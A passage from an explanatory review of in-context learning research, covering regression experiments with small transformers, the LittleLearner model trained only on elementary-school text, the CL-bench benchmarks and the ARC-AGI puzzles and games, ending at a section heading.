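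Some of the protection carried over to a different dataset. After training on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of small photographs, the 2024 method scored 56.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet with five examples. Adversarial querying had about the same clean accuracy but only 14.2% robust accuracy. Both datasets show everyday objects, so this transfer is easier than one to X-rays would be. The 2024 method also kept 44.1% robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet when the team raised the limit to 12/255, but that is a larger change of the same kind, and the team did not test shifted pixels or stickers.

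## Small transformers that learn a function from their prompt

The few-shot image classifiers mostly reused features from earlier training, and MAML also changed its weights for each new task. In-context learning leaves all of a language model's weights fixed, which makes it hard to tell what the model has learned from the prompt. Researchers study this with small transformers trained only on number problems, because they can then control every function that appears in training. These networks can learn new functions if they were trained on enough functions with enough variety, but they do much worse when the new function is of a different kind from those in training.

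### The laboratory model

The usual set-up follows *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). The prompt lists some inputs and the outputs of an unknown function f, followed by one more input:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

The transformer has to output f(xₙ₊₁). Training uses millions of such lists, usually with a different function in each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the predictions. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the transformer on new functions.

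In most experiments f is linear, so it multiplies each number in the input by a coefficient and adds the results. With two numbers, f(u, v) = au + bv. Suppose the prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −1. The first example shows that a = 2 and the second that b = −1, so

f(3, 2) = 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4

This is easy for anyone who knows that f is linear. Nothing in the prompt indicates that it is, so the network can only get that assumption from its training.

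If the outputs contain random noise, it is better not to fit the examples exactly. Ridge regression, a standard method for this, pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. With a noise variance of 0.25 and coefficients that usually lie near zero, it estimates 1.6 and −0.8 from the same two examples and predicts 3.2.

### How fixed weights can compute a new function

A transformer's attention layers compare the current input with earlier parts of the prompt and combine information from them. In a simplified version called linear attention, the similarity of two inputs is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The similarity of (3, 2) to (1, 0) is therefore 3, and its similarity to (0, 1) is 2. Multiplying each similarity by the output of that example and adding the results gives

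3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4

The weights contain a procedure for combining the examples in the prompt, not the coefficients 2 and −1, so the same procedure computes a different function when the prompt changes.

The recipe is exact here because the two example inputs are perpendicular and have length one. With random inputs it is approximate, and the approximation improves with more examples. The recipe is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, starting from coefficients of zero. A transformer with more layers could take more steps.

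*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proved that transformers with suitable weights can approximate both least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, and ridge regression, which adds a pull towards zero, but left open whether training finds such weights. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), trained transformers improve at rates that resemble gradient descent or the faster Newton's method, but it is unclear whether explanations based on simplified networks apply to standard ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites tests in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed on prompts from a different distribution. A network that carried out least squares would have kept working, so the exact mechanism remains unsettled.

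### Selecting a function or learning one

There are two main accounts of how such a network learns a function from its prompt. In the first, it has stored the functions from its training and uses the examples in the prompt to select among them. In the second, it has acquired a general learning procedure, such as ridge regression, and uses it to compute the function's coefficients from the examples. Under both accounts, the network should do well on familiar functions, so tests need unfamiliar ones to tell the accounts apart.

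Bayesian statistics gives the best possible version of selection. The predictor starts with a prior, the probability of each function before any examples, and updates it according to how well each function fits:

new probability of function i ∝ prior of i × exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of function i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose training included only function A, with coefficients (2, 0), and function B, with coefficients (0, −1), equally often. On the two examples above, A's squared errors total 1 and B's total 4. With σ² = 0.25, A gets a probability of about 99.8%. The prediction for (3, 2) is then 5.98, close to A's answer of 6, although the correct answer is 4. More examples from the function that produced these two would bring the prediction closer to 6.

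The same holds for any fixed prior. A function with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero however well it fits, because the formula multiplies by the prior. The predictor can blend functions in the prior's support, meaning those with a prior above zero, while the examples leave several plausible, but with enough examples it settles on the closest one. Predicting this way also gives the lowest average error on the training distribution, so a perfectly trained transformer should be confined to the functions it was trained on.

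However, ridge regression is the best Bayesian method for a Gaussian prior that covers all linear functions. The accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, and the practical question is whether a trained network behaves as if its prior covered more functions than its training data did.

### Good selection among familiar functions

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function classes. One mixture combined linear functions of 20 numbers with linear functions in which only two of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. Given 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients exactly, the network trained on this mixture did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone. Networks trained on only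 one class did poorly on the other, even though both classes are linear.

The team then trained networks on straight lines and cosine waves of a single number. The network trained on both predicted well for a line or a wave alone. For a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable when one dominated, but became erratic and did not follow the examples in the prompt when both contributed substantially.

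Rare functions gave a similar result. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on the extremely rare ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that the networks could select among the function classes they were trained on with almost no loss of accuracy, and found little evidence that they could do more. But the training mixtures contained only one or two classes, so the experiments could not show what much more varied training would do.

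### The number of training functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of functions used in training. They drew a fixed pool of linear functions of eight numbers, trained a transformer on noisy examples of them and tested it on new functions from the same distribution. They compared its predictions with those of ridge regression and of the ideal selector, which considers only the functions in the pool.

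When trained on a pool of up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the ideal selector and did poorly on new functions. With larger pools, it began to beat the selector on new functions and behave more like ridge regression. Training longer on the same pool made the transformer more like the selector if the pool was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and more like ridge regression if it was above. Large pools therefore led the transformer to a general method, even though memorising the pool would have given a lower training error.

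The threshold rose only to about 32,000 functions for inputs of 16 numbers and about 65,000 for inputs of 32. The space of possible functions grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the transformer cannot have succeeded by storing an example from every region of that space. Raventós and colleagues also tried a selector that treats each stored function as a blurred region instead of a point. The transformer still beat it, so imprecise memory is unlikely to explain the transformer's success.

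The general method may not be permanent. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analysed artificial documents generated from a limited set of tasks. Above a diversity threshold, the general solution appeared first and lasted longer with more tasks, but a specialised one eventually replaced it. In the regression experiments, a smaller transformer trained for four times as long did not revert, though it might have with more training.

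*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by sets of 8 to 1,024 Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before. At every stage of training, the transformer's behaviour closely matched one of four simple predictors, two that memorise the training chains and two that generalise.

### The range of training functions

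The pool of functions came from the whole space of linear functions, so every new function had similar ones all around it. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the space out of training. Each of their functions had ten coefficients whose squares added up to 1, so it was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Two functions separated by a small angle give similar outputs, and two on opposite sides of the sphere give opposite outputs.

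The team chose one point on the sphere as the pole and drew the training functions from a cap around it. The cap's half-angle is the largest angle between a training function and the pole, so a half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. They trained 12 transformers, one for each half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt contained 50 pairs, and the last pair was the test. Each training prompt used a newly drawn function. They then tested the transformers on functions from narrow bands between the pole and the opposite side of the sphere.

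When the half-angle was below about 120°, the networks predicted well inside the cap and increasingly badly outside it. From about 120° upwards, they predicted about equally well everywhere, including directly opposite the pole. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°.

The angle of the training cap seems to matter more than the share of functions it includes. The threshold was near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. In ten dimensions, a 105° cap was not enough, even though it covers about 78% of the sphere.

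Success outside the cap means that these networks were not ideal selectors. For a test function 175° from the pole, the closest function in a 120° cap is 55° away. Even with unlimited examples, a selector that settled on it would have an average squared error of

2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85

on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The transformers' error was far lower. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more already beat the selector outside their caps, though they did not yet do well there. Goddard and colleagues leave open what wider prior, if any, would reproduce this behaviour.

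Inside their own caps, the networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares when the prompt contained few examples, because training had already ruled out most functions. Above the threshold, the networks performed much like least squares, although their error did not reach exactly zero after ten noiseless examples, whereas the error of least squares does.

The team also trained 480 networks to see how the width of the cap interacts with the number of training functions, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. They found three regimes:

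- With too few functions, the network fitted its training functions but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many functions from a narrow cap, it handled new functions inside the cap but not outside it.
- With many functions from a wide cap, it handled new functions over the whole sphere.

The boundaries were diagonal, so neither number alone determined the result. The 120° threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, but it changed with the type of problem:

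| Type of function | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Linear, without noise | 120° |
| Linear, with noise | 135° |
| Linear, but with a yes-or-no output | 135° |
| Small neural network, all weights drawn from one sphere | 60° |
| Small neural network, each layer's weights drawn from a separate sphere | 135° |

The success over the whole sphere is compatible with the failure on sums of lines and waves. Every function on the sphere has the same linear form, so one procedure for finding coefficients works for all of them. A line plus a wave has a different form, which networks trained on lines and waves separately were never trained to fit.

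### What the training functions need to have in common with the test

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a result for linear attention with very long prompts. Suppose a network trains on some functions that depend only on the first of three numbers and others that depend only on the second. It can then handle a function that depends on both, even if no such function appeared in training. It fails to the extent that a new function depends on the third number. If the new functions lie at an angle θ from everything that combinations of the training functions can produce, the error is

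q sin² θ + σ²

where q is the number of independent directions in the training functions and σ² is the unavoidable noise. Experiments with a small standard transformer showed the same pattern.

This helps explain why, in other experiments, transformers failed on linear functions perpendicular to all their training functions, but it does not explain the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains functions that combine to produce every other linear function, so by this rule every network in the sphere experiments should have succeeded. The threshold probably comes from something the simplified proof leaves out, such as limited training or the more complicated attention in standard transformers.

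Developers might then want to include as many unusual tasks as possible, but Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, identified a trade-off. In work first released in October 2025, they proved that an ideal selector's error on a new task shrinks roughly in proportion to

log(1/π) / T

where T is the length of the prompt and π is the density of the training distribution at that task. Under a bell curve, log(1/π) grows with the square of the task's distance from the centre. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme tasks are less rare, it grows only with the logarithm of that distance, so the network needs fewer examples to identify a remote task. But a network needs more training tasks to learn from a heavy-tailed distribution reliably.

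Their experiments with linear functions were consistent with this. With unlimited training tasks, drawing the tasks from a bell curve worked best for small shifts, and drawing them from a heavy-tailed distribution worked best for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Their proof about selection assumes the ideal Bayesian predictor, which the networks on the sphere did not match outside their caps. The proof is therefore a better guide to how quickly a network identifies a rare task than to whether it can generalize beyond its training support.

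Training on more tasks can even increase the error. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a linear-attention model when the training and test functions may emphasise different directions. The error falls as the number of training functions grows if the emphasis matches, but it can rise if the test functions lie along directions that are weak in training. This is probably because the network learns to discount those directions more accurately when it trains on more functions. The team's measure of alignment also predicted the errors of standard transformers. For more general tasks, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the error in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. The limit includes a term for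 the distance between the training and test distributions.

### Building an unsupported task from supported steps

A task with a prior of zero may still be feasible if it can be divided into familiar steps. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) start from the same Bayesian argument. An ideal selector can never choose the whole task, but it can choose each step if every step has a prior above zero. The authors prove that the total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, the whole task fails at most 10% of the time, but a single badly learned step can still make the result wrong.

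They tested this on seven-digit addition with Llama 3.2, a language model with about 3 billion weights, after fine-tuning it on six-digit addition and the other operations in its plan. To add 4,312,587 and 2,145,306, for example, a plan of this kind first adds the leading six digits, 431,258 + 214,530 = 645,788, and multiplies the result by 10. It then adds the last digits, 7 + 6 = 13, and sums the two results to get 6,457,893. The model's confidence in the correct output varied less from step to step with this kind of plan than with one that included seven-digit additions as steps. The plan with seven-digit steps did worse than asking for the answer directly.

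The team supplied the plans, so the experiment does not show that a model can find a good decomposition on its own. This solution also differs from the one on the sphere, where the network handled new functions in a single step.

### From small networks to language models

Small transformers can learn a new function from their prompt with their weights fixed, but whether they do depends strongly on their training data. More training on a small pool of functions made them worse at new ones, so the amount of data is a poor substitute for variety. These conclusions are hard to reach with a large language model, because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text or calculate the ideal predictor for them.

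For the same reason, the thresholds do not carry over to language models. There is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, or to measure the angle between translating a sentence and correcting a program. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like language by turning the numbers into tokens, but training barely reduced the network's error.

Large models show signs of selection. Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country, using eight examples in the prompt. The larger model was right 60% of the time when the examples pointed clearly to one rule, but only 20% of the time when several rules could explain them. This fits the idea that examples mainly help a model identify a task it already knows, although a general learning procedure would also benefit from clearer examples. To tell the two explanations apart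 in a language model, researchers need a task that they can be confident was missing from its training.

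## A language model schooled only to fifth grade

In 2026, one team trained a language model from scratch on text suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade (about age 10 or 11), so that they could control what it already knew. Worked examples in the prompt helped the model slightly with elementary-school maths but not with harder problems. Much stronger models can use new knowledge from a prompt, but in a test published in early 2026, the best of them solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks that depended on that knowledge.

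### GPT-3 and the wrong labels

In-context learning from a few examples, also called few-shot prompting, became widely known through GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right without examples and 80% with them. But its training text contained plenty of arithmetic, so the examples may have taught it to add or may only have shown it that the task was addition.

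Two years later, Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Their paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reports that accuracy usually fell by no more than about five points across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still helped because they showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format an answer.

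This suggests that examples mostly select a skill the model already has, one of the two explanations that researchers tested with small transformers. However, Min and colleagues used tasks such as judging the tone of a review, which resemble a lot of ordinary web text, so their experiment could not show what happens when a skill is missing from the training text.

### Filtering the web down to fifth grade

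Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tried to remove everything above fifth grade:

1. They dropped every passage in which more than 5% of the words were ones that people usually learn after the age of 12.
2. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, judge the grade level of a sample of passages, then trained two smaller classifiers on its verdicts and ran those on the rest. Using Gemini for the whole collection would have cost about $46 million.
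3. They removed passages with notation such as x², square roots or integrals. This caught only another 0.1% or so.
4. They removed passages containing words that were much more common in the rejected text than in the accepted text.

Filtering left 88 billion tokens. The team put excluding text above fifth grade ahead of keeping all the elementary-school text. On 460 passages from textbooks and reading lists, the filter rejected all the text above fifth grade, but also about 65% of the elementary-school text, mostly the longer and more complex passages.

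The team had used those passages while building the filter, so a check on a separate set of graded texts is better evidence. The filter kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages for older pupils, and only three of those it kept contained clearly advanced ideas. The team also searched the finished corpus for 126 technical phrases from the curriculum for higher grades, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and found at least one in about 0.09% of passages. That is probably still many thousands of passages in a corpus this large, so the model had a little exposure to advanced terms.

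The resulting model, LittleLearner, has 5 billion weights and took 100 hours to train on eight high-end AI chips. The team also trained a second model with the same design and in the same way, but on unfiltered text from FineWeb-Edu, so differences between the two should come from the filtering.

LittleLearner writes fluently enough to answer open questions. It described gravity as "the force that pulls everything down". But it also gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, describing Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as "a cat with two faces", and E = mc² as a mathematical constant that is also the name of a Star Wars character.

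### Scores by school grade

The main test was MathCAMPS, a set of computer-generated maths problems that each match one item in the US school curriculum. In a typical second-grade problem, Leo finds 27 stones, gets 11 more from his sister and gives 13 to a friend. The solution is

27 + 11 = 38, then 38 − 13 = 25

The team removed questions that were easy to guess or contained their own answer, as well as a sixth-grade category whose problems were really third-grade addition and subtraction. The remaining problems from above fifth grade score about the same as the elementary ones on a standard readability formula, so harder language is unlikely to explain the failures.

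LittleLearner did about as well as its twin on elementary-school problems and fell further behind as the grade level rose. The gap remained when the team gave both models 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On eighth-grade problems, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as its twin according to the paper's main text, but about two-thirds as many according to the appendix. Both models had almost stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that LittleLearner lacked the ability altogether, since a hidden ability should have surfaced in so many attempts.

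Science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* gave a similar result. LittleLearner's accuracy dropped sharply from questions within the elementary curriculum to those beyond it, while the twin did about equally well on both.

School grades are only a rough guide to what will be difficult for a network. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. The twin did not follow the school order either. LittleLearner is therefore a poor stand-in for a ten-year-old, and the team warns against using it as one.

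### Worked examples and explanations in the prompt

To test in-context learning, the team used a version of LittleLearner with some fine-tuning as a chatbot. They put three solved problems in the prompt and tried three ways of writing the solutions. The table shows the percentage of MathCAMPS problems the model solved.

| Examples in the prompt | Up to fifth grade | Above fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
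| None | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| Final answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The best style of examples raised the elementary score by 2.8 points but made no difference on the harder problems. The other two styles made performance much worse. LittleLearner matched the length of its answers to the examples, so examples without written steps probably led it to skip steps it needed. As in the experiment with random labels, the form of the examples clearly affected the model, but here it did not give it a new skill.

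The team also tried short explanations of the method, written in simple words by Gemini. The one for a sixth-grade division topic works through 3,432 ÷ 12 = 286 digit by digit. The explanations did not change the style of the model's answers or its scores.

This evidence has gaps. The paper's appendix describes handwritten solutions only for 43 elementary-school topics. If the team used only those, the examples didn't include the methods LittleLearner needed for the harder problems. The explanations did cover harder topics, so their failure is stronger evidence, but they were only a few sentences long.

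The paper also reports the prompt experiments only for LittleLearner. Without results for the twin, it is hard to tell whether the examples failed because the training text was filtered or because a model this small learns little from any prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may be weaker at this size than in the largest models. A fairer test would give both models short and long versions of the same lesson on a sixth-grade method and compare how much each improved.

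### Larger networks and reinforcement learning

The team trained LittleLearner in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights. The larger versions were much better at elementary-school maths and somewhat better at sixth- and seventh-grade problems, many of which still rely on elementary arithmetic. On eighth-grade problems, size made essentially no difference. The smallest LittleLearner beat its twin on elementary problems, and the team thinks this is because advanced material took up none of its limited capacity.

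Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. After fine-tuning the model on simple word problems and reading questions, the team rewarded it for correct answers to maths problems. They trained one version only on elementary problems and another on problems from all grades. Both improved on elementary maths and slightly on harder problems, and the choice of training problems made no difference. The twin gained much more on the harder problems.

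The choice of practice problems may explain part of this. During training, the team repeatedly narrowed the set to problems that the current model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. A problem that the model never solves earns no reward, so the model cannot learn from it in this kind of training. LittleLearner probably never solved most eighth-grade problems, whereas the twin could solve some of them and build on those successes.

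The amount of training was also small. Fine-tuning used about 46 million tokens, roughly a two-thousandth of the original corpus, and reinforcement learning ran in stages of 150 to 300 steps. The twin learned more of the advanced material with the same network design, so the design did not prevent LittleLearner from learning it. Longer training on middle-school text might well have worked. The twin also did poorly on the harder problems. A 2-billion-weight version solved only 4.6% of them, and the matching LittleLearner solved 1.1%. Changing how the models read numbers raised those scores to 10.3% and 1.8%.

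### New knowledge for much stronger models

Nobody has trained a frontier model only on elementary-school text, but researchers can write material that no model has seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, did this for *CL-bench: A Benchmark for Context Learning*. Experts in various fields wrote 500 contexts containing new knowledge, with 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Some contexts are fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Others alter real facts and definitions, or use very recent or obscure material.

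The benchmark's inputs average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest have 65,000. The prompt contains all the new information a model needs, so the model cannot fail because of a bad search. About half of the tasks build on solutions to earlier tasks in the same context, but the benchmark does not test whether a model improves over a long series of tasks, as an agent on the job would need to.

Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A prompt can therefore give a strong model new knowledge. Dou and colleagues point out that only the knowledge in these tasks is new, and that the model already learned the reasoning skills in training. LittleLearner lacked both the knowledge and the skills, which may be why a short explanation helped it so little.

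The models did worst when they had to find a pattern in data or work with a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying written regulations, but most models solved less than 15% of those based on an unfamiliar mathematical system. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%.

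The scoring is strict. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets them all. If a model met each of 17 requirements with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, it would solve

0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24%

of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also did the grading. Its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and human reviewers found a similar level of accuracy in a sample of 100 answers. With so many requirements per task, a few grading errors can still change the result, so small differences between models don't mean much.

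In one task, the prompt contains the manual for a fictional drone-delivery system. A user wants to send hazardous material in gusty wind and asks for a command to bypass the safety checks, but the manual lists no such command. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one, but its safe alternative omitted the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response failed because it met only two of the four requirements.

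A separate benchmark with a similar name, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and workout logs. The best of ten models, the newer GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the 405 tasks. Models often mixed up the people in group chats. These tasks differ too much from the expert-written ones for the scores to show whether GPT-5.4 learns from a prompt better or worse than GPT-5.1.

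### Rules that the models overlook

Many of the failures are near misses, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026). GPT-5.1, with a medium amount of reasoning, met 76% of the individual requirements in *CL-bench: A Benchmark for Context Learning* but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 tasks, it missed exactly one requirement. About three-quarters of those missed requirements were local rules, meaning rules in the context about the form of an answer or the checks and steps it must include.

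For example, a user might ask a model to find anomalies in a stream of numbered events. The context includes a rule that if a reserved number is missing, the log must contain the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that notices the gap but leaves out the label fails the task. The user's question would not mention the label, and about 77% of the benchmark's local rules could not be inferred from the question alone. However, 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, so very few depended on undisclosed preferences of the test writers.

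Zhong and colleagues first tried twelve existing methods, including better ways of searching the context and having the model criticise its own answer. None raised the share of solved tasks by more than one point. They then made the model work in four steps:

1. List the rules in the context that a valid answer must follow.
2. Write a draft with that list in view.
3. Check the draft against each rule.
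4. Repair anything that breaks a rule.

This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, which the team describes as the best result on the benchmark at the time. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.1% to 22.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 14.1% to 19.4%. The list's content mattered, since the model did worse with a list from a different task than with no list. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation brought no gain.

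The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the graders checked, although the model never saw the grading criteria. GPT-5.1 could therefore find nearly all of these rules when prompted to look for them, so its problem was very different from LittleLearner's missing maths. Some of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark, because the team used examples from other tasks to show the model what a good list looks like. Even with the list and the repairs, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks. It met 81% of the individual requirements, up from 76%, so it often failed to follow rules it had found.

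## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

The strongest language models can now work out the rules of a game that nobody has explained to them, whereas LittleLearner could not pick up a sixth-grade method from its prompt. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can adapt to a new task without retraining. Part of the rise came from software that lets a model remember more of what it has done, and outsiders don't know how much the models had practised on similar games.

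### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test (short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, since a high score on a familiar task may only reflect a lot of practice. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this small made-up example, 0 stands for an empty cell and the other digits for colours.

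| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 |
| 0 5 0 | 3 5 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 4 | 1 0 0 |

Every coloured cell falls to the bottom of its column. In the new grid, the 2 drops one row. The 6 also drops only one row because the 1 is in its way, so the answer has 6 0 0 in the middle row and 1 0 2 at the bottom. Neither example shows two coloured cells in the same column, but a person will probably assume that one solid object can't fall through another. ARC puzzles may depend on basic knowledge of objects, shapes and simple physics, but not on language or school subjects.

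The real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The best entry in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded.

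ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with more steps, and people take about five minutes to solve each puzzle. In May 2025, the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% (ARC Prize, *Results*).

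ARC Prize lists human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each puzzle, not that a typical person solves them all. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. Astra's 95.8% may therefore be well above what most people would score.

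### Test-time training

The main advance on the first ARC test in 2024 was test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it has to solve. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used it as follows:

1. Hide the answer to one of the puzzle's own examples and treat it as a practice question. The puzzle above gives two practice questions, since either example can serve as the clue for the other.
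2. Make more practice questions by rotating or mirroring all the grids, or by swapping colours. After a rotation the cells fall sideways, but the rule is still consistent within each question.
3. Fine-tune a small set of additional weights on these questions.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, reverse the transformations and choose the most common answer.
5. Start afresh for the next puzzle.

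Test-time training raised accuracy up to sixfold compared with the same fine-tuned models without it. With it, a model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Combined with a system that writes a program for each puzzle, the model reached 61.9%, about the same as an average person. Fine-tuning the model on similar puzzles beforehand proved essential.

The method also worked on the private set, whose puzzles the developers had never seen. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), voting over transformed versions of a puzzle raised accuracy on this set 2.6-fold, and test-time training then roughly tripled it. The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) names test-time training as one of the main reasons.

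The winner of the 2025 competition also used test-time training, with a 4-billion-weight model that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Researchers still study the method in small specialised systems, for example in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). The current leaders are general-purpose models, and ARC Prize's descriptions of how these models were tested mention saved notes and reasoning but no weight updates. The companies run the models on their own servers, so outsiders can't directly check whether the weights change. The effect of test-time training normally ends with the puzzle, unlike that of a lasting weight update.

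### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win. The player has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

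Ten members of the public tried each game. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of the ten finished it on their first encounter. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Models also have to learn quickly. The score for each completed level is

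(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level. A model that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, completing only the first three gives at most

(1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%

To score 100%, a model must finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the human baseline. This is harder than matching an average person, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

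ARC Prize tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, all models have the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes they write. The adapted one uses each company's own memory features for its model, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long history before it fills the context. The table shows scores on the private games reserved for commercial models.

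| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 79%, and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 70.3%, citing ARC Prize. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the set-up for Fable's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapted one, since the standard score was lower.

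### How GPT-6 Astra played

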